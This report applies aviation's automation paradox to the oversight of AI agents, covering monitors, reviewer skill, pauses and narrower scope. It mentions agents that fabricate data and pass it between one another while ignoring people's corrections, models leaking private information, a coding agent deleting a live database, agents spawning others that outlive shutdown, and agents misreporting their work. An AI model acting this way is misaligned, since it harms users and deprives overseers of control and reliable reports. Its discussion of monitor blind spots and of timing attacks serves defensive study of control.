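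Ghanem suggests judging each kind of action separately, by how serious and reversible its consequences are, how urgent it is, how easily someone can verify it, and how exposed it is to attack. A person should approve an agent's changes to a company's payroll records, because waiting does little harm. When an agent is containing an attack on a computer network, delay may do great harm, so software may have to act first, within limits that people set beforehand. If an action is irreversible, too fast for people to monitor, and no automatic check can judge it reliably, the safest choice is to keep the agent from taking it. Most office and programming work can wait, so slowing agents at the few points where they could do lasting damage seems better supported than constant human review or complete reliance on monitors.

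In any of these arrangements, according to Ghanem, people still decide what the system should do, answer for the results, and have the last word on shutting it down.

### Whether automated monitors recreate the paradox

An automated monitor can recreate the paradox for the people who oversee it. As the monitor improves, they see fewer failures and have less reason to look at anything it hasn't flagged. Gan and Gan's model predicts that an organisation will then invest less in its people's ability to find errors themselves. The overseers also face Bainbridge's impossible task again, because they now have to check the monitor.

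The monitor may take away people's ability to audit the agents' work, find out why something went wrong and repair it. It doesn't take away their ability to step in during a failure, though, because nobody could have reviewed 1,000 events an hour. People usually have hours or days for audits and repairs, so a company has a better chance of recovering these skills in time than an airline crew has of relearning how to fly out of a stall.

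The danger depends a lot on how the monitor fails. If the agents stop automatically when it breaks down, the failure is obvious and does little harm in work that can wait. The failure is harder to notice if the monitor keeps running but approves harmful actions, because everything looks normal.

This second kind of failure is more likely if the monitor and the agent share the same blind spots. Ghanem adapts a formula from research on software faults to show why:

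share of tasks where a fault escapes = (agent's fault rate × monitor's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the two fail independently, and positive if they tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose that a tenth of tasks are awkward for both:

| Type of task | Share of tasks | Agent makes a fault | Monitor would miss it | Fault escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
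| Awkward | 10% | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| All tasks | 100% | 2.9% | 17% | 1.7% |

If the agent's and the monitor's failures were independent, a fault would go undetected in about 0.5 per cent of tasks (2.9 per cent × 17 per cent). The true figure is more than three times as high because the monitor misses 58 per cent of the faults that this agent makes. A test with faults planted evenly across all tasks would not reveal this, since the monitor would miss only 17 per cent of them. To find out whether its monitor works, a company therefore has to test it on the agent's own mistakes.

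Buying the monitor from another company may not solve this, because developers train their models on much of the same public material. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. He thinks fixed-rule programs and mathematical proofs are more independent checks for the kinds of fault they can detect. But he calls his central claim a hypothesis, because nobody has yet directly measured whether AI systems that write, defend and test software all fail together.

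Using different models also helps less once agents rely on one another's output. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which four agents, built on models from at least two companies, were organising an event. One of them invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another to look the list up, the second agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

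People don't automatically provide an independent check either. A reviewer who reads the monitor's output before forming her own view will tend to repeat its mistakes, so there is good reason to have her record her judgement first.

### One fault in many copies

Thousands of copies of one AI model can run at once, and a fault in one is probably in all of them. Scharre therefore tells militaries to consider the combined damage that all weapons of one type could do, not only the damage from one. Such common-cause failures can change the risk even when the average number of failures stays the same.

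Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day, and its staff can contain up to 20 failures a day. The table compares copies that fail independently with copies that all fail when one rare condition occurs, such as a particular date.

| Over 10,000 days, on average | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
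| Days with at least one failure | About 950 | 1 |
| Failures on such a day | Nearly always 1 or 2 | 1,000 |
| Failures beyond what staff can contain | Almost none | 980 |

The independent failures give staff regular practice and never overwhelm them. The shared fault may cause no failures for 27 years and then 1,000 in a day. The usual calculation of expected harm gives the same result for both cases unless the analyst treats the harm from 1,000 simultaneous failures as more than 1,000 times the harm from one, and assumes that staff mishandle a larger share of failures when more arrive at once.

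Copies also have an advantage, because a developer who finds a fault in a model can correct every copy with one update, while an airline has to train each pilot separately and some will forget. If the fault appears in only a few copies first, the developer may be able to fix the rest before they fail. Releasing a new version to a small group of users first provides that chance, although it would not help with a fault triggered by a particular date.

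### Where the comparison with aviation fails

AI agents are not ultra-safe systems. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which AI models leaked private information in roughly 40 per cent of tasks that involved summarising meetings between several parties, even when explicitly told to protect it. A leak in a test is much less serious than a plane crash, but airlines go millions of flights between fatal accidents. Amalberti's argument about systems that almost never have accidents doesn't yet fit AI agents. Bainbridge's argument fits better, because it requires only that a machine does the work and a person has to check it.

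Frequent failures also give people something to learn from. An airline pilot may never experience a real stall, but a programmer who uses an agent will probably see it make mistakes every week. She therefore has less reason to trust it blindly, and researchers don't have to wait decades to measure how often she catches its errors. However, experience with common mistakes may not prepare her for a rare and serious one. Reid and colleagues add that companies seldom publish what they learn, partly to protect their reputations. Public databases mostly record dramatic cases, such as a coding agent that deleted a live database, and miss the subtle failures that companies find and fix internally. Aviation has much better systems for sharing this kind of information.

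The most important difference is that many agents, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop partway through a task. An agent halfway through a spreadsheet can wait for days if necessary. This removes much of what made the handover on flight 447 so dangerous, because the person can take as long as she needs to understand the problem and doesn't have to finish the task herself.

A company should know the limits of a pause before relying on one. The stop has to reach everything the agent has started. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may have launched others that keep running after it shuts down, so they recommend passing the shutdown on to those agents and giving every agent a time limit. A pause also can't undo a payment or recall data that has already reached another organisation. The comparison with an aircraft in flight is still fair for agents whose work can't safely wait, such as those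 defending a network under attack or keeping a telephone system running.

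## Whether people and organisations can be kept ready for rare failures

Many agents can stop when something goes wrong, but some work has to continue, and somebody must be ready to do it. Some researchers think organisations can train people for rare failures. Others think nobody can rehearse a real surprise, and that engineers should build systems that people don't have to rescue.

### Rehearsing a surprise

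After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, Sweden's radiation safety regulator commissioned *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (Paries and Somvang, 2017), a review that separates several kinds of surprise. People may never have thought of an event, or they may have expected it but not known when it would come, how big it would be or what would cause it.

Drills suit foreseeable events whose timing is the main unknown, such as a building fire. The loss of airspeed readings on Air France flight 447 was this kind of event, because the airline knew that the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, could ice over. The stall warning also stopped when the stall got worse, which was closer to something nobody had thought of.

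Paries and Somvang want organisations to practise their emergency plans often, with a reasonable amount of surprise, since people who only rehearse a script become overconfident in it. They also report evidence that more of the usual training, in set responses to foreseen situations, may leave people more unsettled by an unforeseen one.

Rare failures are hard to rehearse realistically. Oliver and colleagues point out that simulator programmers have little data on how airliners behave at extreme angles. A pilot in a simulator also knows that he won't die. They quote a specialist who argued in 2010 that pilots cannot learn to manage their own reactions to such an emergency without the consequences of real flight.

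Experiments support part of each position. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested airline pilots on stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a simulator. The pilots responded well when the events came as they do in routine training, but much less consistently when the same events came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who had practised with varied, unpredictable faults did better in a later test involving a surprise than pilots who had practised with predictable ones. So varied training seems to help with similar surprises, although the experiment was small and the test came soon after the training.

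Perrow proposed not building the systems that produce these surprises. Paries and Somvang doubt that this would eliminate the unexpected in modern large-scale technology, but they think simpler and smaller systems would surprise people less often and make it easier to understand what had happened and recover. They therefore recommend simplicity as well as training. The remaining disagreement is over how well practice prepares people for events that no trainer imagined. This is hard to test because whoever designs a test has to imagine the event in it.

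### Rules that require practice

American regulators require people in two ultra-safe industries to practise, and one of these is nuclear power. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before working alone again.

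That is only 56 to 60 hours a quarter, and in a plant that is running well, operators spend most of that time monitoring, which Bainbridge thought did little to keep people skilled. The other requirements probably matter more for readiness. Every operator must pass an operating test each year and a written examination in each training cycle, which can last up to two years. The standard programme lists 27 exercises, some done every year and others every two years. They include coolant leaks, loss of electrical power, failed instruments and a malfunction of the automatic controls that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators can do these in a simulator that closely reproduces their own control room. A plant may use its own programme instead if the NRC, the nuclear regulator, approves it. NRC inspectors aim to watch both control-room work and this training every quarter, though they can postpone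 a visit.

The minimum for airline pilots is much lower. According to eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, pilots must have made three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. Landings in an approved simulator count, and the rule does not require pilots to land by hand. Haslbeck and colleagues tested long-haul captains who were making about ten landings every 90 days, far above the American minimum. About a quarter of them still strayed outside the limits of a licence test.

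Regulators tried to persuade airlines to exceed this minimum. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) alert described earlier, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), encouraged more flying by hand, but airlines could decline the advice. According to AVweb's news report on the alert, *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the FAA had found an increase in handling errors in its flight data.

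The FAA suggested that pilots practise hand-flying when their workload was low and they were outside the airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical spacing. That airspace runs from 29,000 to 41,000 feet and includes the height at which flight 447 got into trouble. The suggestion is sensible, because a pilot who drifts off altitude there may come close to another aircraft. But it means that on ordinary flights pilots get almost no hand-flying practice in the thin air where long-haul crews spend most of their time.

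Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general examined what the FAA knew about pilots' practice, in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The report found that the FAA had no sufficient process for assessing how well pilots monitor automation or fly by hand, according to AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016). Gan and Gan also cite its finding that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. The FAA therefore could not readily tell whether the 2013 advice had changed anything. The auditors had interviewed managers at only nine of 81 airlines, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016), but the gap in the FAA's own records doesn't depend on that sample.

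The FAA repeated its advice in May 2017. Werfelman (2017) reports in *Maintaining Manual Skills* that it wanted airlines' policies to encourage hand-flying and crews to weigh the risks when deciding whether to do it at a given time. European airlines also set their own policies. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, found that some airlines required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height.

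### Compulsory training in stalls

Simulator training has changed more than everyday flying has. Under eCFR's *Pilots*, a rule that the FAA adopted in November 2013, every American airline pilot must practise the following every two years:

- slow flight by hand
- a loss of reliable airspeed, flown by hand
- departures and arrivals on instruments, flown by hand
- recovery from an upset, meaning an extreme or unintended attitude
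- recovery from a full stall

This covers much of what the crew of flight 447 lacked. The simulator must be of a high standard, but an airline that can show a shortage of suitable simulators may get permission to use another method for up to a year at a time.

Airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply. The Flight Safety Foundation reported beforehand that many simulators did not yet have the data for full stalls and upset recovery. The FAA cautioned airlines to check that their simulators had been evaluated for these manoeuvres, because pilots might otherwise learn responses that would be wrong in a real aircraft.

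The rule leaves two gaps. It doesn't specify the altitude at which pilots must practise handling a loss of reliable airspeed, and the crew of flight 447 had practised it in a scenario set just after take-off. It also calls for "instructor-guided" experience of a full stall, so pilots know the stall is coming. That should teach them what a stall feels like and how to recover, but the 2013 experiment suggests they may still respond poorly to an unexpected one.

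Nobody knows how much the training has helped. Loss-of-control accidents have probably become rarer since 2014, but the worldwide figures include many airlines that the American rule doesn't cover, and manufacturers changed aircraft over the same years. These accidents are also too rare among American airlines to compare the years before 2019 with those after. A better test would put an unannounced stall into ordinary simulator sessions and compare pilots who had recently done the training with pilots who were nearly due to repeat it. Gan and Gan cite encouraging evidence from medicine, where simulation with deliberate practice taught particular skills better than traditional clinical training did, but this evidence doesn't show that people can still use those skills when frightened.

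### How much skill to hold in reserve

None of these rules specifies how much skill an organisation needs. Gan and Gan, who used a model to show that a better automated checker can lead managers to keep less human skill, propose a way to calculate this. An organisation first decides how well its people must detect errors while the checker is down, and converts that into a required amount of skill. It then allows for the skill they will lose before new training can help.

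Suppose the required skill level is 1 and people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period. Training starts when the checker fails but has no effect until four periods later, and nothing else adds to their skill in the meantime.

| Time since the checker failed | Start with 1 | Start with 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 period | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 periods | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 periods | 0.729 | 1.000 |
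| 4 periods | New training counts | New training counts |

An organisation that starts with exactly what it needs falls short after one period. To have 1 left at the last decision before help arrives, it must start with more:

starting skill = required skill ÷ (share kept each period)^(lag − 1) = 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

The power is three although the lag is four, because people make the first decision before any skill has faded. The reserve needed grows quickly with the lag, from 1.11 if training took two periods to take effect to 2.09 if it took eight. The organisation would need less if some trainees were already partway through a course, or if people regained skill by doing the checking themselves during the failure. The 10 per cent and the four periods are invented figures, so a real organisation would have to measure its own.

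Retraining people after a failure does not protect decisions made before the training takes effect. Keeping a reserve of skill can be affordable. In Gan and Gan's illustration, requiring organisations to catch at least half of all errors during any failure adds nothing to costs for those with the two weaker checkers, because they already keep enough skill. It adds about 15 per cent to costs for the organisation with the strongest checker.

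Managers also have a quicker remedy, which is to accept more false alarms. A reviewer who would normally stop only the cases that look clearly wrong can start stopping doubtful ones too, which immediately catches more errors without any gain in skill. If the organisation with the strongest checker lets false alarms rise from 5 to 20 per cent of sound work when the checker fails, it detects 50.6 per cent of errors instead of 21.5 per cent. To catch 90 per cent of errors, it would need about half as much skill as it would under the 5 per cent limit.

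The drawback is that people hold up 200 of every 1,000 sound pieces of work instead of 50. A software company can tolerate that for a week. The crew of Flight 447 had no equivalent option, because they had to act on the stall warning or ignore it.

### Planned outages and planted errors

Paries and Somvang compare one approach to resilience with vaccination, in which a small exposure prepares the body for a large one. Software companies have taken this approach further than most organisations because they can break something for a few minutes without hurting anyone.

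*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google's engineers, describes Chubby, a service that Google's programs use to coordinate, for instance by making sure that two of them don't change the same thing at once. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams began building services that couldn't work without it, and each real failure then caused trouble for users. The engineers responded by making Chubby less dependable on purpose. They set a target for how much of the time it should work, and if it beats that target in a quarter, they switch it off for a while. With a target of 99.99 per cent, it could be down for about 13 minutes a quarter. Teams that have come to depend on Chubby too heavily find out soon afterwards, during an outage the engineers have prepared for.

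This is a small example of the paradox, and the remedy gives up a little reliability to keep readiness. The engineers say this remedy exposes unreasonable dependencies quickly, but that is their own account, not a controlled comparison. Netflix did something similar with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when staff are there to respond. These deliberate faults mostly test whether the software can recover by itself, but they also prepare people if the recovery depends on them.

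Airport security has better measurements. Officers search X-ray images of bags for weapons that almost never appear, so the screening software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. It then tells the officer that the threat was false, whether or not she found it. The results give managers a detection rate that they could never get from the few real weapons.

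Laboratory work explains why this might help. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that people had become less willing to say they saw a target, not worse at telling targets from clutter. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted into periods when targets were rare.

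Planted threats therefore seem to work in the same way as accepting more false alarms, by changing how readily people act on a suspicion. This makes them a good remedy for inattention and undue trust, but a poor one when people no longer know what a dangerous item looks like. They also test only what somebody thought to plant. As Gan and Gan note, a good score on planted errors shows only that people can detect errors of those kinds.

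### Handing over slowly, pausing and doing less

Other remedies require little skill from people. One is to hand over control gradually. The crew of flight 447 would have had time to think if a computer had held the last good attitude and power while it showed them what had gone wrong. Under United Nations Regulation 157, for example, a car that drives itself in its lane must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops itself.

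Those ten seconds are useful only if the machine can still do the job during them. When the automation itself has become dangerous, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX, a gradual handover doesn't help, and people need a fast way to switch it off.

An automatic pause, like the five-second halt in the 2010 flash crash, works even if no one notices the fault. Limiting what a system can do is a stronger safeguard, because if the system can't cause a particular harm, preventing that harm doesn't require a pause or someone to intervene.

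A system can pause only if it has a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without causing harm. A train can reach one by stopping along most of its route, and a stock market can reach one by closing. Paries and Somvang give the example of a nuclear plant that shuts down automatically in an earthquake, which protects people but halts the plant's output. An airliner at 35,000 feet has no safe state, because it can fly level only until its fuel runs out, and a pilot or autopilot must keep it level until then.

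A system may still need attention after it has shut down safely. The reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat, and three reactors melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. Engineers therefore have to ask what a system will still need after it stops, and how long it can go without it.

### Applying the remedies to AI agents

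The company in the earlier example has 50 agents that together make 1,000 tool calls an hour, with an automated monitor and one human reviewer. Each remedy would protect the company from a different problem.

| Remedy | Main cost | Protects against | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review without the monitor | Staff time and slower work | Loss of skill | Steady scores on new cases with the monitor off |
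| A reserve of skill | Training beyond daily needs | Monitor failures that outlast a few decisions | Reviewers meet the target until trainees are ready |
| Planted errors | Review time, and the risk that one escapes | Inattention and undue trust | Reviewers catch more of the agents' real errors too |
| Planned outages of the monitor | Lost agent work | Hidden dependence on the monitor | Fewer problems in each later outage |
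| Gradual handover | Engineering, and a longer run for a faulty agent | Staff who don't know what the agent was doing | Staff take the right next step sooner |
| Automatic pause | False stops | Harm that is too fast for people | Every agent stops within the limit in a test |
| Narrower scope | Work that people must do or forgo | Harm from the barred actions, whatever the cause | Agents try the barred actions and fail |

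Planted errors probably take the least time. If the reviewer checks 60 calls an hour and 1 in 100 is a planted error, she sees about 100 of them a month, which takes 1 per cent of her time. If she catches 80, her true detection rate is probably between about 71 and 87 per cent. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious decline within a month or two. The software must remove any planted error she misses before an agent acts on it.

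The same method could test an assumption in research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm. In some control schemes, a trusted but weaker model chooses a few outputs for people to audit, and the designers assume that an audit always exposes an attack. Gan and Gan point out that this depends on the auditors' skill, so a scheme could become less safe if their skill declines, even if its monitor and budget stay the same. Researchers already write sample attacks to test such schemes, and could also use them to score the auditors.

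Planned outages need more care. The company could switch off the monitor for an hour each quarter and confine the agents to copies of its data, losing about 1,000 tool calls of useful work. The exercise would show which teams had stopped checking anything themselves. However, an outage on an ordinary day would test people on ordinary cases. If the monitor fails because the agents have moved on to a new kind of work, people will have to check unfamiliar cases, so some exercises should include them.

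An automatic pause that stops agents too readily can take up more of a reviewer's time than it seems. Suppose the agents make 1,000 calls an hour and each pause takes the reviewer three minutes to clear. If the monitor wrongly pauses 1 per cent of calls, clearing those ten pauses takes half her time. At 20 per cent, there would be 200 pauses an hour, and the company would need ten reviewers or would have to slow the agents to about 100 calls an hour. Without more reviewers, accepting more false alarms slows the agents down, so the company can do it in an emergency only if their work can wait.

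For a gradual handover, an agent could finish its current step, start nothing new, and leave a record of what it had changed and what remained to be done. Separate software should keep that record, because a faulty agent may misreport what it did. The company could test the arrangement by stopping agents without warning and timing how long staff took to find the right next step with and without the record.

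Managers need a way to compare tasks when deciding where to narrow the agents' scope. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a scoring system developed at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander. Managers score each role on how much expertise and how much resilience the organisation would lose if the role were automated, and on exposure to regulation and damage to trust. If the score for expertise or resilience is 0.70 or more, a person keeps the job. High scores on the other two mean that the AI is supervised or only assists.

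The method makes managers consider the loss of a fallback before they automate. Ordinary calculations of savings leave this out. But the cut-offs are the researchers' own judgement and may be too lenient. In one of their examples, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback and little ability to spot new threats scores 0.61 for lost resilience, so it passes that test. They also propose a warning when agents do 80 per cent or more of a process by time, but drop it if a regulator requires a person at some stage, even though this requirement doesn't show that the person could do the work.

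The order in which a company adopts these remedies matters. If it first makes sure its agents can stop safely, then its reviewers have time to think and it needs a much smaller reserve of skill. It may need none for work that can wait until the monitor is back. Practice then matters mainly for the slower jobs of finding the fault and repairing the damage. For work that can't wait, the company still needs the full reserve.

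It should also plan for failures that come at the worst moment. Gan and Gan note that an attacker who could choose when to strike would do so just after the checker fails, when people are least able to catch errors. Keeping people's skill above a minimum level at all times limits the damage whatever the timing, although an attacker could still send more than people can inspect. Agents that stop automatically whenever the monitor goes down couldn't exploit the gap, as long as the stop doesn't rely on the monitor to trigger it.
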